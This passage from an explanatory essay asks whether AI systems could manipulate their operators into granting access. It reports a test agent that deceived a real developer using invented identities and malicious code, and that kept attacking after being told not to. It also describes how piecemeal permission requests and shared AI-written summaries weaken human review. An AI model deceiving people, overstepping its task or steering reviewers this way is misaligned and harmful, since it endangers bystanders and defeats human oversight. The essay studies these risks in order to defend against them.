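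The agent sought approval for its code to help it finish the test, and there was no sign that it aimed to be free. AISI had already given it internet access, which a boxed AI would have to ask for. It didn't try to break out of the isolated environment it ran in or to persuade the AISI staff running the test. The person it pressured was an outsider who didn't know about the test.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She is right that hacking is to be expected in a hacking test, and AISI hadn't explicitly forbidden social engineering. But AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, and the agent chose to deceive a stranger. An agent with an ordinary task could also need someone's approval.

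### Did the agent understand the people it tried to deceive?

The agent had some idea of how people would react to its messages. It researched the project's maintainers before approaching them. In an extract from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to make support from one invented identity look independent of the other. This was a simple use of theory of mind, since almost any reader would trust a second opinion more if it seemed to come from someone else.

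The agent was much worse at judging how these people would respond. The maintainer didn't give in to the invented support, and others became suspicious. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also seems to have mistaken the real developers for part of the test, even though it reasoned that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was probably real.

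AISI warned against reading too much into the incident. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, and neither condition matches how the public uses these models. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the test within the rules, but agents also went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions. In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

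A later investigation suggests the agent's apparent mistake was less innocent than it looked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the agent's work from just before the attack, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding statements which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With enough of these statements, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with 16 added statements. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

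Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that he must be an AI agent because his project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also use these assistants. Every reason that the researchers judged invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks.

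If they are right, an AI can be dangerous to people without understanding them well, because it may ignore what it does know about them when they are in its way. The evidence is limited because the follow-up was itself a simulation and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. AISI has given METR the records for independent review.

More than one model has behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, in which the agent could attack someone who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%. Anthropic's newer models hardly ever did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so the improvement in safety may be smaller than it appears.

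These percentages count attacks on simulated people, whether or not the attacks persuaded them. In the real incident, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose, so the agent gained only brief access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but added that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

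### Why the accidental cases went further

The people most affected by AI in these cases mostly weren't its targets. Lemoine lost his job after arguing on behalf of a model that apparently wasn't trying to get anything from him, and GPT-4o's supporters campaigned for over a year, with no evidence that the model had recruited them. An AI did target the maintainer, but he refused. Chatbots that researchers told to be persuasive beat human experts in short conversations, so these cases don't show that AI systems influence people best when they aren't trying.

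The cases also involved very different numbers of people. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so a tiny share of them could produce a large campaign. The July agent approached only a few people. Even if it could persuade half of all maintainers, it would have a 50% chance of failing with the first one, so we can infer little from one refusal about how often such an attempt would work.

The agent also asked for something much harder to grant. GPT-4o's supporters at first asked OpenAI only to keep offering a product it already sold. The agent had little more than a day to win over strangers, and soon after it approached them, somebody publicly warned that its code was malicious. Lemoine and GPT-4o's supporters had much longer to form their opinions, in conversations they chose to continue.

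Accidental influence is also easier to notice than deliberate influence. Lemoine spoke to the press and GPT-4o's supporters posted under their own slogan, but someone deceived by an AI might not know it. AISI discovered the July incident only because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The record may therefore be missing deliberate attempts that worked, although this is not evidence that there have been any.

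An AI that planned to exploit an operator's trust later could earn it by being pleasant every day as well as useful. There is no documented case of this, and an operator who is fond of an AI may still refuse to break a rule for it. But the friendliness would be hard to recognise as preparation, because until the AI asked for something, its conversations would look much like those in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

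## How would an attempt fare against trained staff and shared decisions?

The software maintainer who refused the July agent's code had no special preparation for dealing with a deceptive AI. An AI company can prepare its operators better by training them to resist manipulation and warning them about the systems they supervise. It can also require several people to agree before an AI gets wider access, so that winning over one of them isn't enough.

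### What training achieves

Many employers train their staff to resist phishing, a kind of social engineering in which an attacker uses email to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The employer sent each of them one imitation phishing email a month for eight months and recorded who clicked the link.

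At the start of the trial, employees were randomly assigned what they would see after clicking. A fifth were assigned an ordinary error page. The rest were assigned training material, which was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and used either a generic example or the email that had just fooled them.

The training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the required annual security course clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

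Nearly 10% of the staff had clicked at least once after one month, and 56% had after eight. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for a given email, the eight-month figure would have been about 65%, so some employees were more careful than others. But most of the staff clicked at some point, so retraining a careless few wouldn't have solved the problem.

The result was poor partly because employees hardly looked at the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but completing the written version brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself taught them something.

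An AI company could insist on longer and better training. Its operators also have more reason to think carefully about a request for network access than a nurse has about an email on holiday rules, which she may open between patients. Still, the trial is a good reason not to treat a completed course as evidence that someone will refuse. Prison officers have also begun relationships with prisoners despite anti-corruption training.

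### What a warning has to tell people

A warning takes much less time than a course, and an employer can show it just before a conversation starts. Whether it works seems to depend on its content.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI wrote it, others were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 points on average. The labels made no clear difference, even though about 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

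*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labelling a chatbot as an AI makes it less persuasive, shortly before a European Union rule began requiring chatbots to identify themselves. In live conversations with 1,500 British adults, a chatbot argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as an AI. It moved another group by 6.3 points after they also saw its instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim.

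The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Learning the AI's goal made participants argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't become noticeably angrier or leave sooner.

An employer can't tell its staff what a misaligned AI's hidden aim is, because it doesn't know, but a general warning may be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in participants' attitudes by about 48%. Also telling participants which way the AI would argue had no clear added benefit.

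Other evidence on warnings is less encouraging. The pop-up that Carrella and colleagues tested didn't remove the advantage of targeted advertisements. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes research in which warning users that an AI was biased didn't help them avoid its effects. Such a warning may fail because users can't tell which parts of the AI's output to discount, whereas people who know that an AI is trying to change their minds can look for counterarguments.

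Operators may also benefit less from warnings than the public did. People who test AI systems for a living already know that these systems can manipulate people, so a general warning might give them as little new information as the label gave the British participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of a disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, and operators would see one every working day. Even in these favourable trials, about half of the persuasive effect remained.

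An AI adviser that watches a conversation and flags suspected manipulation also seems to help, though it raises some false alarms (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, *LLM Wardens*, 2026).

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. The article summarises an experiment that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, studying an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme helped farms and recommend whether to expand it or end it.

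The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of measuring a farm's success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

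The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. Many probably had no view of their own yet. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a 2026 article from the German AI news site KIberblick. But even analysts who had already chosen a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

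The participants were mostly unaware of how much the agent had influenced them. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its opinions.

Experience, confidence in their own expertise and distrust of AI didn't reliably protect the analysts, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The researchers tested only 50 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked three stocks with an AI's advice, and those who considered themselves more expert moved less towards the AI's ranking. The results may differ because Herdağdelen and colleagues' analysts knew the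 statistical methods well but were new to farming. An operator may similarly be new to the system that an AI is trying to enter.

These experts were sensible to agree with the agent, since both options were reasonable, they lost nothing by agreeing, and the agent was very useful to them. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An operator who has seen similar results for months has good reasons to trust an AI's advice.

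A request for release also differs from these choices because a rule usually forbids granting it. The agent had less influence on the question with the most obvious consequences, which was whether to expand or end the programme. The preference it was assigned by coin flip shifted the analysts' recommendations on that question by about 17 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with 72 points on the four earlier choices.

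### How much three signatures add

Suppose three people must all approve an AI's request for network access, and the AI has a 5% chance of winning over each of them. If they judge the request independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 12%. A single reviewer with the same 5% chance of being won over would almost certainly approve at least one of those 1,000 requests.

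Now suppose none of the three reviewers has time to read the technical details, so they all rely on the same AI-written summary. If the summary fools one of them, it may fool them all. An attempt could then succeed 5% of the time, as if there were only one reviewer.

Real reviewers would probably fall somewhere between judging independently and always agreeing, and even a small amount of shared judgment removes most of the protection that comes from having three of them. In the next table, the summary convinces either all three reviewers or none in some share of cases, and they judge independently in the rest. The last column adds a 10% chance that an attempt leads to a report, after which the company switches the AI off for good.

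| How often all three rely on the AI's summary | Success in one attempt | Success within 1,000 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts if a report can end them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0125% | 12% | 0.12% |
| 1% of cases | 0.06% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 10% of cases | 0.5% | 99% | 5% |
| Always | 5% | Almost 100% | 33% |

The last column shows the AI's chance of eventually succeeding if it keeps trying until it succeeds or a report ends the series. This chance is *s* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the probability that it leads to such a report. For independent reviewers that is 0.000125 / 0.100125, or about 0.12%. A one-in-ten chance of a report on each attempt therefore makes the AI about a hundred times less likely to succeed in a long series of attempts. Reporting helps much less when the AI has a good chance of succeeding early on.

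These inputs are invented, but they show where a company could gain most. If training made each reviewer 9.5% less likely to give in, as it did for staff at UC San Diego Health, the independent reviewers' chance of all giving in would fall from 0.0125% to about 0.009%. Adding a fourth independent reviewer instead would lower it to 0.0006%. Better still, a company could have someone check the AI's claims against the system itself, because another reviewer who reads the same summary adds almost no protection.

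Reviewers can make the same mistake even if they never speak to one another, because some messages fool many more people than others. In the phishing trial, about 13% of the emails led to a click. At that rate, three employees chosen at random would all click about 0.2% of the time. But if all three received the email about the vacation policy, which fooled 31% of its readers, they would all click about 3% of the time. An AI that has found a convincing reason for wider access will probably give it to every reviewer.

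A second opinion from an AI may not help if it comes from the same model as the first. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues gave an AI agent no instructions about what to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So three reviewers who each consulted their own copy of the agent would usually get the same advice, and might take their agreement as confirmation. IT之家 says the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

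The reviewers may also persuade one another. If the AI wins over a respected engineer, it gains an advocate whom the other two have known for years, and they may be less wary of her than of the AI. Or each reviewer may sign because she assumes the others have checked. At Clinton prison, staff skipped hundreds of bed checks, which left very few of the apparent barriers in place.

The AI's chance of success also depends on how many reviewers must approve a request. With a 5% chance of persuading each of three independent reviewers, it succeeds 0.0125% of the time if all three must agree, about 0.7% if two are enough, and 14% if any one can approve alone. A company that lets more people approve requests alone, so that work doesn't stop when someone is on holiday, makes manipulation more likely to succeed.

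Reviewers can take a few simple steps to stay independent. KIberblick suggests writing down your own inclination before asking the agent, and asking it for the best argument on the other side. A company could have each reviewer record a decision before hearing the others' views. These steps take time, and reviewers would have to take that time even when the AI's request is holding up somebody's project.

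### One plea or many small requests

Shared decisions guard well against an AI that makes a dramatic plea for its freedom. The AI reveals what it wants, asks for something that clearly needs several people's approval, and gives whoever hears the plea something worth reporting. The AI-box games tested this kind of request, which may be the kind a real company is best prepared to refuse.

Small requests are different because few companies would require three people to approve an agent's access to another folder. Suppose that full access to a company's systems consists of 20 separate permissions. An AI that asks three independent reviewers for all of them at once has a one-in-8,000 chance of getting them. If it instead asks one busy administrator for each permission when a task requires it, and he approves 80% of such requests, it gets about 16 permissions. He also has no particular reason to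 report the requests, because each one concerns a task that somebody gave the agent.

By the time a committee meets to discuss the AI's access, the important choices may already have been made. Something similar happened in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment. The coin flips on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% result. But it suggests that an AI could influence an outcome without openly arguing for it, by steering decisions that nobody considers important.

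A harmless and useful agent would make many of the same requests, so examining each one more closely doesn't help much. It makes more sense to regularly review everything staff have granted the AI and ask whether they would have granted all of it at once.

Some people may be willing to give AI systems a lot of authority even if no AI persuades them to. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. According to Newsweek, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that does a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine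 human oversight.

Believing that AI should have more authority in the distant future is very different from giving an AI unauthorised access today, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone at Anthropic would do so. But reviewers who hold this belief may be easier to convince that the time has come, and colleagues at the same company are more likely to share it than three people chosen at random. When three colleagues share a decision, adding someone from outside the company would therefore help more than adding a fourth colleague.

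### Pressure from outside

Training prepares operators to refuse an AI, but the pressure to say yes may come from other people. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues as a private citizen that AI companies should pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving rapidly, and competition could then prevent the companies from slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

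This argument is about theft and competition, and it doesn't depend on an AI persuading anybody. But it shows a weakness in shared decisions, because a committee can keep refusing only while its company can accept the consequences. If a rival is about to deploy a similar system without restrictions, all the reviewers have the same reason to approve, and they have it at the same time. Their decisions are then no longer independent, even if each of them reads every technical document and completely distrusts the AI.

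An AI that wanted more freedom could warn its operators that a rival might overtake them. If the facts were true, this would be fair persuasion, and a reviewer trained to spot lies and flattery would find neither. She could check the claim about the rival, but she would still have to decide whether being overtaken is worse than the risk of giving the AI more freedom, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

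Customers can apply pressure too, as GPT-4o's supporters did when they got OpenAI to restore the model for a while. This pressure works on executives rather than operators. After an engineer has refused an AI access for months, her managers may tell her to grant it, and they are harder to refuse than a chatbot.

### How companies treat the risk

The large AI companies have disagreed about whether to test models for dangerous persuasion before release. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address the problem through other measures, including its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

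In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The update also addressed the possibility that a misaligned AI might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down.

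Researchers disagree about the risk as well, according to a 2026 survey by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

Both companies' persuasion policies mainly concern what people might do to the public with a persuasive model. A model well below Google DeepMind's threshold could still talk one administrator into granting a series of small permissions. If three people had to sign off and each checked the model's claims independently, even a model far above the threshold could fail. A company that wants to know its own risk would therefore have to test its approval process along with the model.
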